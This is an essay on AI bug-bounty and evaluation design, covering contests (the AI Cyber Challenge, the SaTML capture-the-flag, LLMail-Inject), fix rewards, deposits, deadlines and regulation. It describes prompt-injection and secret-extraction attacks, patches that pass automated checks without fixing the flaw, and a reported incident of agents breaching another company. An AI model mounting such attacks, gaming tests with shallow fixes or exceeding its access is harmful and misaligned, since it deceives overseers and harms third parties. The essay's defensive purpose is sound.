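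The first three awards fall steadily to half their value by the deadline. If a team proves a flaw immediately and submits a patch halfway through the allotted time, it earns 2 points for the proof and 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the patch. Linking the two correctly adds half their sum, 3.25, for a total of 9.75. A team that stops at the proof earns 2. If a team links the proof and patch incorrectly, the 3.25 points are subtracted instead of added.

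To discourage guessing, the organisers then multiplied each team's score on a program by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team loses almost nothing, at 50% it loses 6%, and at 40% it loses 13%.

The organisers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs and some of their own, so a patch that stopped only its author's attack would usually fail. In the semifinal, a team could patch only the flaws it had found itself. That rule hurt teams that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them, so the organisers dropped it for the final.

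The weighting affected the ranking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1, but a fault in its system for submitting patches left it with 14.2 points for patches, and it finished sixth. Trail of Bits scored 52.4 for proofs and 100.9 for patches, and came second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15.

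The systems did less well on real flaws, meaning those nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 real flaws found and 11 patched. According to CyberScoop, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues, who later had access to the full records, count 25 real flaws found and 12 patched. The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only about half of the real ones by this later count.

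Many of the machine-written patches were also wrong in ways that automated tests missed. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the proofs for all 63 flaws and had people review every patch that passed the automated checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other. To fix an endless loop, for instance, an agent would often cap the number of repetitions and leave the mistake that caused the loop. Both agents used a model from early 2025, so newer models may do better. Among the finalists, about 80% of the top two teams' patches were accurate, compared with 32% for Theori, which came third. Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points.

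The contest shows that organisers can score repairs automatically and still get useful results, at least where they can rebuild a program and rerun an attack in minutes. But a chatbot's developer has no set of planted jailbreaks with known repairs to score entries against.

### Contests with builders and breakers

Google's objections to paying for jailbreaks included the difficulty of saying when two of them are the same. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, describe a programming contest that used repairs to answer that question. It had three phases of about two weeks each:

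1. Builders wrote a program to a set specification, such as a bank and a cash machine that communicate securely. They earned points for correctness and speed.
2. Breakers read the builders' code and submitted tests that exposed faults. A computer checked each test against a reference program. A security exploit cost the builder four times as many points as an ordinary mistake and earned the breaker the same amount.
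3. Builders fixed the faults. If one fix dealt with several failing tests, the organisers treated those tests as a single flaw, and the breakers who had found it shared the points.

Suppose an exploit is worth 20 points and three teams each report one against the same program, so the builder loses 60 points. If she shows that one fix stops all three, she loses only 20, and each breaker's award falls from 20 points to about 6.7. This rewards builders for repairing their programs and breakers for looking for flaws that others will miss. To stop builders from passing off a large rewrite as one fix, the organisers rejected any fix that corrected more than one mistake.

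In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests. The computer rejected 15,314, and builders addressed 2,252 of the rest with 375 fixes. Judges reviewed most fixes in a minute or two and rejected 30. But builders left more than 7,000 valid tests without a fix. Teams with no chance of a prize tended to skip the last phase, so prizes for the top few places encouraged fixes mainly from teams that could still win.

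A similar rule could help with disputes over duplicates in AI bounties. It could require a developer that closes a report as a duplicate to show one change that stops both attacks. This test would be less decisive than in the contest, because retraining a model may weaken two unrelated attacks at once and stop neither completely.

For language models, the closest equivalent was a 2024 competition at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Each defence had to stop a chatbot from revealing a short secret in its instructions. Teams could add their own instructions, a filter written in ordinary code, and a second filter that used a language model. The organisers then checked that the chatbot still answered unrelated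 requests properly, and 44 of the 72 defences passed.

The attackers could first practise on each defence with random secrets. In the scored stage, the secret stayed fixed and the number of attempts was limited. The best attack extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts, and the best defence was the one the fewest attackers broke. The top three on each side won cash and a travel grant.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Only 4% of the 137,063 recorded chats succeeded, but one success is enough to expose a secret. All three winning defences planted decoy secrets to mislead attackers, but the winning attackers soon learned to recognise them. Adding a few defensive layers around a 2023 model was evidently not enough, even for a very narrow task.

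Still, the organisers could pay for good defences without finding a perfect one, because they ranked the defences against each other. An award for an unbreakable defence would have gone unclaimed. The contest had no third phase in which teams could repair their defences and face another attack, so it tested only their first attempts.

Two of the three winning defence teams also won prizes for attack. Ruef and colleagues likewise found that breakers who had built a qualifying program themselves were significantly more likely to find security bugs. People who have tried to defend a system seem to know where other defenders will go wrong, which is a reason to invite them to both attack and defend.

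Most AI contests only let outsiders attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection challenge in which entrants attacked defences that the organisers had chosen, even though several of the researchers had also worked on the SaTML contest. Gray Swan's contests work the same way. Fixed defences make attacks easier to compare, and records of the attacks are useful to anyone training a filter. But an entrant who sees how to improve the defence has nowhere to submit the idea and can't win a prize for it.

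### What an outsider can repair

The SaTML defenders did not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. An outsider working on a hosted model cannot change them either, but she can still contribute to a repair.

The quickest contribution is a detection rule. Our researcher could send the email company a rule that flags messages addressed to AI assistants, though it would probably become outdated within months. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* already announces similar rewards for ordinary software, for people who write new detection plugins for OSV-SCALIBR, Google's free tool for finding vulnerable components.

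A test set would stay useful for longer. She could write 50 variants of her delivery notice and 50 genuine notices that resemble them. The company could then train the model on half of them and keep the rest hidden to test later versions. She doesn't need access to the model's weights to do this, and she may be better at it than the engineers because she devised the attack.

An outsider could also propose a change to the system's design. For example, Guan's advice to cut back each coding agent's tools and keys outlines a complete fix. But design changes are the hardest contribution for an outsider to get right, because she doesn't know which features customers depend on or what else the change would break.

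Some developers publish their guardrail models, so an outsider can download one, train it on the new attack, measure how many harmless requests it now blocks, and submit the finished improvement. Outsiders can only supply examples when the filter is proprietary, as Anthropic's classifiers are.

Paying for fixes directly suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because outsiders can often contribute only tests and examples for jailbreaks. A bounty for complete fixes to biology jailbreaks would therefore attract few serious entries, however large it was.

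### Grants and in-house repair

Grants pay for an attempt instead of a result, so they suit research that takes months and may fail. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company's cybersecurity grant programme had reviewed more than a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, on subjects including prompt injection and automated defence. The company also began to offer small grants as credits for using its models. OpenAI says the projects produced "critical insights" but doesn't name a product that changed because of them. Grant-holders keep the money even if no developer adopts their work.

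Developers can also put more of their own people on repair. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" in which AI agents find vulnerabilities, reproduce them, identify who is responsible for the affected code and write patches for people to review. It grew out of an emergency effort involving more than 250 staff, who closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI later had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes.

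Follow-up checks found that some fixes engineers had merged into the code were not running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* therefore lists "A merged patch is treated as done" as a common bottleneck and recommends an independent retest of the deployed fix. Google's Patch Rewards rules, by contrast, let a contributor qualify for a reward once her patch has been in the project's code for a month, whether or not anyone has installed it.

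OpenAI supplies all the figures itself, and a low rate of reversed fixes shows that few of them caused trouble but doesn't show that they resist attack. More importantly, the Defense Factory fixes software and infrastructure. An agent can add a missing access check, restart the service and rerun the exploit. It has no comparable patch for a universal jailbreak, although the same process could tighten the permissions of a product such as the email assistant.

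The emergency effort also offers evidence about why flaws go unfixed. OpenAI began by collecting existing findings into one backlog, so some of the 53 issues were probably already known but unfixed. OpenAI closed the issues when managers gave the work priority over almost everything else, and it did not need to change the bounty rules to do so.

### Would paying for fixes make things worse?

A reward for fixes could lead people to make the easiest change that qualifies, which for the email assistant is to block the reported sentence. The multitask model predicts this if the organiser can measure whether a fix exists but not how good it is. In Zhang and colleagues' test, reviewers rejected about four in ten apparent repairs, which suggests that the worry is justified.

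Rewards for fixes should depend on how well they withstand attacks that the fixer hasn't seen, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, and a person should review whatever passes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, that review took two person-weeks for 110 apparent repairs, or less than an hour each, which a company could easily afford for serious flaws. Shallow fixes are also common without any reward. After Guan's report, for example, Anthropic blocked one command without being paid a bonus for the fix. A reward based on hidden tests is unlikely to produce worse fixes than that, but a reward based on the developer's word that the flaw is fixed might.

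People might also create the flaws they are paid to remove. Google rewards maintainers for patching their own projects, so a dishonest maintainer could add a weakness and later collect money for removing it. In 2024, investigators discovered that a contributor had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils after spending years winning the project's trust, though presumably for a larger gain than a patch reward. Google's rules reduce the incentive by giving little weight to single-bug fixes and capping the number of submissions, and the project's history shows who wrote each line.

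An outsider has little opportunity to plant flaws in a hosted model, since she can't change the code or the weights, but she can hold back flaws she has found. Our researcher could report the delivery notice in English, earn a bonus for a filter that stops it, and then report the Portuguese version she had ready from the start. She could also exaggerate the harm if the bonus rises with severity. An organiser can reduce both problems by having someone with no share in the money judge severity, and by letting other people attack her filter before she is paid. If the Portuguese notice gets through, she loses the bonus and somebody else may collect the reward for finding it.

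The objection in principle is that a company should fix its own product, not pay strangers to do it. Customers who buy an email assistant can reasonably expect the company to employ enough engineers to stop it from leaking invoices. This objection is much weaker for open-source software, where volunteers owe their users nothing and large companies depend on their work. Several of those companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, are contributing $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation for open-source security, according to a report carried by longform.social. These companies' tools produce many of the reports that maintainers now have to handle, so it seems fair for the companies to pay for some of the repairs.

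A company that sells an AI product remains responsible for repairing it, whoever contributes to the repair, and still bears the cost if it funds the reward. The danger is that it treats the reward as a substitute for engineers. Bounty organisers have begun to ask finders to do more of the repair work. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google now gives extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix, and it accepts a merged patch as the stronger proof it now requires in some tiers of its open-source bounty. That is reasonable where the finder can write the patch. An AI developer that asked for the same would mostly receive suggestions, and its own engineers would still have to build, test and deploy the fixes.

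## Designing a programme that carries findings through to fixes

Withholding a researcher's pay until a flaw is fixed punishes the wrong party, because the developer controls the fix. Suppose the email company offers $10,000 for a finding, pays only after a lasting fix, and fixes 40% of the flaws it accepts as valid. A valid finding is then worth an average of $4,000 to the researcher, and the company saves $10,000 each time it leaves a flaw open.

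It makes more sense to pay her for the finding and find other ways to press the company to repair it. A programme could combine seven elements, some of them better tested than others:

| Element | Who has tried or proposed it |
|---|---|
| Full pay for a valid finding | Usual in AI bounties |
| Separate fund for mitigations | Google and DARPA, for ordinary software |
| Bonus for breaking a claimed fix | No exact precedent in AI; Anthropic's repeated bounties on its classifiers come closest |
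| Deposit that the developer can lose | No known AI programme |
| Response deadlines | OpenAI and Anthropic, for acknowledging reports |
| Published fix rates and times | Proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave; developers publish fragments |
| Serious open findings block release | Proposed by Clymer and colleagues as a limit on risk |

### Full pay for the finding

The company should pay in full once triage confirms that an attack works, even if nobody knows how to stop it. The payment also has to compete with whatever else a researcher could do with a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell one on a black market. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys from that market itself. It buys any jailbreak priced below what a novice attacker might conceivably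 spend, and it assumes that such a novice has less than $30,000. This keeps cheap jailbreaks from attackers, but it also gives sellers another customer and could draw more people into selling jailbreaks.

The obvious cost is that the developer pays for findings it never fixes. Researchers can game the rule by splitting one weakness into several reports or by exaggerating the harm. The developer can cheat more easily because it grades the reports. If it calls a serious finding minor, it pays less and has less to explain later.

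Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute the severity of flaws even with an established testing organisation like FAR.AI. They want each developer to publish a grading standard detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would publish the total number of overrides. Specialists' time is expensive, and researchers may appeal every decision if appeals are free, so the programme would probably need to charge a small fee and refund it to anyone who wins.

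### Money set aside for mitigations

Repairs compete with new features for engineers' time. A separate fund would let the people responsible for safety pay for engineering work, test sets built by outsiders, and retests without having to justify prioritising each fix over new features.

The easiest way to cheat is to relabel existing spending. If the email company already planned to spend $150,000 on filters, it can charge that work to the fund, spend the money it saved on something else, and fix no more than it would have without the fund. The programme could ask what the company spent last year and tie each payment to a particular report. That would catch obvious cases, but an outsider will rarely know what the company would otherwise have spent.

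Money for shared work is harder to replace in this way. A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose shared datasets that every affected developer could use to train its classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is hard to tell how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A common fund could pay for each dataset once, but every developer would have a reason to let its rivals contribute most of the money.

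### A bonus for breaking the fix

For 30 days after the email company announces a fix, the programme could pay a $5,000 bonus to anyone who can still produce the same harmful result. This would pay researchers to go back to an old flaw, which current rules give them little reason to do. If the fix holds, the company pays no bonuses, but it still has to review the failed claims.

The bonus also rewards people for withholding variants. If our researcher doesn't report her Portuguese version and thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix will miss it, her expected gain from withholding it is 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. The company could offer her $2,500 for a full set of variants with the original report, and reserve the bonus for other people. It could still pay her a fixed fee for the retest, whether or not the fix held. These rules would make withholding less attractive but wouldn't rule it out,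 because she could pass the Portuguese version to a friend who could claim the bonus.

The company can avoid triggering the bonus more simply by never announcing a fix. It could leave a flaw "under investigation" for a year, so the bonus needs to be paired with a deadline.

### A deposit that the developer can lose

A deposit would make it expensive for the email company to neglect fixes. The company would pay a sum to an outside body when the programme opened, and get it back as independent retesters confirmed lasting fixes. Similarly, clients in building contracts often hold back a few per cent of the price until the builder has corrected any defects. The bug-bounty platform Cantina already takes deposits, but from researchers rather than companies.

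The deposit has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that fixing a flaw would cost the company $50,000 in engineers' time and lost convenience, and would raise its chance of passing the retest from 10% to 80%. If the company cares only about the money, the deposit at stake on that flaw has to exceed

$50,000 ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ $71,000

A developer that would lose millions by removing a popular feature won't remove it for $71,000, and is unlikely to volunteer a deposit big enough to change that decision. Deposits therefore suit neglected flaws that are fairly cheap to fix, such as a coding agent that holds keys it doesn't need.

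Requiring a company to deposit money for each finding it accepts would give it a new reason to reject findings. It would be better to take one deposit at the start and return a share equal to the proportion of working attacks the company has fixed, with someone other than the company deciding which attacks work. Forfeited money should not go to the retester, who would then profit from failing the fix. It could go into the mitigation fund instead. Some flaws can't be fully repaired, and a company that lost its deposit over them would be better off never hearing about them. The rules therefore have to allow for such flaws, perhaps by returning part of the deposit if a restriction measurably reduces the harm.

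The developer will also want a lenient retester. Developers' recent deals with outside evaluators, who examine their safety work more generally, differ considerably in how independent the evaluator is. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that outside evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

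Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter arrangement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week project, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Whoever holds the deposit could go further by choosing the retester and paying the same fee whether the fix passes or fails.

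### Deadlines that keep running

OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and directs AI safety issues to other channels. An acknowledgement usefully confirms that someone has read the report, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to fixing anything by a given date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

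The email company could set deadlines of three days to reply, 14 days to contain the problem and 90 days to produce a fix that passes a retest, all counted from the day the report arrives. To contain the delivery-notice attack, it could switch off sending whenever the assistant reads a stranger's message. This is crude and some customers will complain, but it lets the engineers work on a more selective fix without leaving everyone exposed.

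With only one deadline, the company would be tempted to block only the exact prompt that was reported and call the flaw fixed. It could also keep asking the researcher for more information and restart the deadline with each question, so the rules should allow one short pause at most. Even at an honest company, deadlines can delay more urgent work, because engineers rushing to finish an old repair on day 89 can't work on a worse flaw reported that morning.

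### Publishing how long repairs take

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long developers take to fix them. Customers could then compare developers, and those slow to fix jailbreaks would look worse.

Average repair times can mislead because they leave out findings that are still open. Suppose the email company fixed four of its nine findings in ten days each, and the other five are still open after 200 days. It can truthfully report an average repair time of ten days, even though the median for all nine is more than 200 days. A better statistic is the share of all findings, including open ones, that the company fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days of the report.

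Longpre and colleagues' reporting tool, FLARE-AI, produces machine-readable reports, which could make such figures easier to compile. It doesn't store reports centrally, so a recipient such as the CERT Coordination Center would have to record the dates and compile the figures.

Publishing these figures could also put developers that invite more reports at a disadvantage, because they will probably have more unfixed findings to disclose, and some customers will prefer a rival that publishes nothing. The figures would be fairer if several developers agreed to publish them together, along with how many people looked for flaws and what they were paid.

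### When an open finding should stop a release

The people who decide when a product launches usually have more influence over engineers' time than the people who run a bounty programme. If a serious unfixed flaw blocks the next release, the people in charge of the launch have a reason to want it fixed.

The simplest rule is that the company can't launch while any serious finding is open. Clymer and colleagues propose a more flexible one, in which a developer releases a model only if its estimated risk is below a set limit. Their estimate compares the expected annual harm with and without the model:

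added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × increase in the chance of success

Safeguards lower the chance of success by adding delay. In the earlier example of daily patching, a novice who works for 60 days gets only as far as he would in 20 days with an unguarded model, and many people would give up before the 60 days were over.

In a hypothetical case, experts expect ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage from each success. They estimate that 1% of attempts would succeed without the model and 1.2% with the guarded model. The added risk is 10 × $100 million × 0.002 = $2 million a year. If the limit is $5 million, the developer can release the model. Then a researcher reports a jailbreak that would raise the success rate to 3%. The added risk rises to $20 million a year, and the developer has to delay the release until a fix brings the added risk back below the limit.

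This rule lets a developer launch with minor flaws open, and it gives engineers a target. But experts have to guess most of the inputs, and a company that wants to launch can choose optimistic experts or set a generous limit. Under either rule, the company can also downgrade the finding or stop looking for flaws a month before launch. A researcher could exploit the rule too, by holding back a serious finding until launch week, when the company would pay the most for it. Fixed prices would reduce the incentive to wait.

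Blocking a release can also leave users worse off. If the old version of the email assistant has ten serious flaws and the new one has two, the strict rule keeps everyone on the old version. The company should be able to launch the new version if it is clearly safer than the old one and adds no dangerous ability, but it should still have to fix the two remaining flaws by a set date.

OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. This is evidence that findings can affect a launch, but a company that decides case by case can also launch despite them.

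### Two ways to spend $300,000

All of this costs money that could have gone to finders. Suppose a developer has $300,000. In Scheme A, it spends everything on rewards. In Scheme B, it pays less for each finding, receives fewer findings, and spends the rest on mitigation and retests.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per finding | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Findings | 30 | 24 |
| Total rewards | $300,000 | $144,000 |
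| Mitigation and retests | $0 | $156,000 |
| Share that get a lasting fix | 40% | 60% |
| Lasting fixes | 12 | 14.4 |
| Cost per lasting fix | $25,000 | about $20,800 |

Scheme B produces 2.4 more fixes than Scheme A from six fewer findings. At a fix rate of 50%, it would only match Scheme A's 12 fixes, and below that it would do worse. If the extra $156,000 left the rate at 40%, Scheme B would produce only 9.6 fixes, at $31,250 each. That could easily happen if the developer used the money for work it would have done anyway.

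These are averages, and the developer would have trouble using a single year's results to tell the schemes apart. If each finding had an independent 40% or 60% chance of being fixed, Scheme B would do worse than Scheme A in about one year in five by chance alone.

The comparison also treats all fixes as equally valuable. Suppose that six of Scheme A's 30 findings are serious and that fixing a serious flaw is worth as much as fixing ten ordinary ones. With a 40% fix rate, Scheme A fixes 2.4 serious flaws and 9.6 ordinary ones, worth 10 × 2.4 + 9.6 = 33.6 ordinary fixes. Scheme B's result depends on which six findings it loses:

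| Findings that Scheme B loses | Serious fixes | Ordinary fixes | Value in ordinary fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary | 3.6 | 10.8 | 46.8 |
| Three serious, three ordinary | 1.8 | 12.6 | 30.6 |
| Six serious | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

If Scheme B loses all the serious findings, it produces more fixes than Scheme A but is worth less than half as much. Scheme A is then better whenever a serious fix is worth more than two ordinary ones. If Scheme B loses three serious findings, that threshold rises to five ordinary fixes.

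Google's experience with higher rewards gives a rough guide to which row is most realistic, if a cut works like an increase in reverse. Cutting rewards by 40% would then reduce total findings by only about 10%, a smaller loss than Scheme B assumes. Reports that Google rated high or critical in severity would fall by about the same proportion, but exceptional reports would fall by about half. The estimate for exceptional reports is very uncertain and comes from ordinary software. Still, it suggests that an across-the-board cut could drive away the researchers whose reports are most useful for repair.

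The developer can reduce that danger by cutting only the rewards for ordinary findings. It could pay $10,000 for each serious finding and $5,000 for each ordinary one. Six serious findings and 18 ordinary ones would then cost $150,000, leaving $150,000 for mitigation and retests. At a 60% fix rate, the result would match the top row of the table. But researchers would have more reason to argue about severity, so this version depends heavily on the published grading standard and the appeals.

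### What European law requires

A developer that would rather not fix its flaws can decline to run such a programme. Any fixes would then depend on whether someone else can make it act.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission says that providers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety chapter to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can also show compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by requesting information, accessing models and recalling them.

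A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to maintain suitable mitigations throughout a model's life. It must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model, and take corrective action if the risk is too high. This is the nearest thing in force to a rule that serious findings block release. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own level of acceptable risk. A reported jailbreak therefore creates a duty to act only if it raises the risk above the level the company chose.

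*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models. It does not cover "AI systems". If the email company builds its assistant on a rented model, the chapter does not require it to stop the assistant from forwarding invoices.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer to an ordinary duty to repair. Its first annex, as reproduced by Prighter, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software, to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks, and to test their products' security regularly. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72, according to a European Parliament summary. As adopted,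 the act applies these reporting duties from September 2026 and the duty to repair from December 2027.

Someone who finds a hole in a coding agent's sandbox should be able to use this law once the repair duty applies, because the agent is software that customers install and the flaw can be patched. The law fits a chatbot on the developer's own servers less well, and it isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in the product. The law also requires repairs "without delay" but sets no number of days, so a developer with no known patch for a flaw could argue that it was working as fast as possible.

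### State law and the courts in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit or set a deadline for fixing flaws that researchers report. A developer could be in breach if it promised such fixes in its framework and didn't make them, which gives it a reason to promise less.

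States can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents, including one that summer in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A large enough penalty could make neglecting repairs expensive for every developer, but a lawsuit usually comes too late to help people the flaw has already harmed.

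Developers evidently take liability seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that sought to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash. The threat of liability could discourage developers from keeping the records needed to calculate a fix rate. To reduce that risk, lawmakers could count a prompt, documented repair in the developer's favour.

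### What the evaluators can make a developer do

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He said the evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and as the companies describe them, neither it nor the September promises requires a developer to fix what an evaluator finds.

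Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei named, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR can't force Anthropic to repair a flaw, but it has some influence because it can publish its findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them. So if Anthropic left a serious flaw open for months, METR could probably say so publicly, which a participant in Anthropic's private bounty can't do.

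OpenAI has offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restricted than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo's team may speak to, and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds.

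Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might never learn of a flaw left unfixed in one of them. The full report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee, but its published terms include no procedure for disputes over flaws that OpenAI declines to fix.

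Goodfire's project is the most directly connected to fixing flaws. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. He thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. That may be a good way to get flaws fixed, but a company that helps build a fix shouldn't also certify it.

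Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Developers could give findings more influence by adding one term to the existing agreements. Whenever an evaluator reported a serious flaw, or found that an old fix had failed, the developer would have 30 days to publish either a date for the repair or its reason for leaving the flaw unfixed. It could describe the flaw in general terms to avoid helping attackers. The evaluator would retest on the promised date and publish the result.
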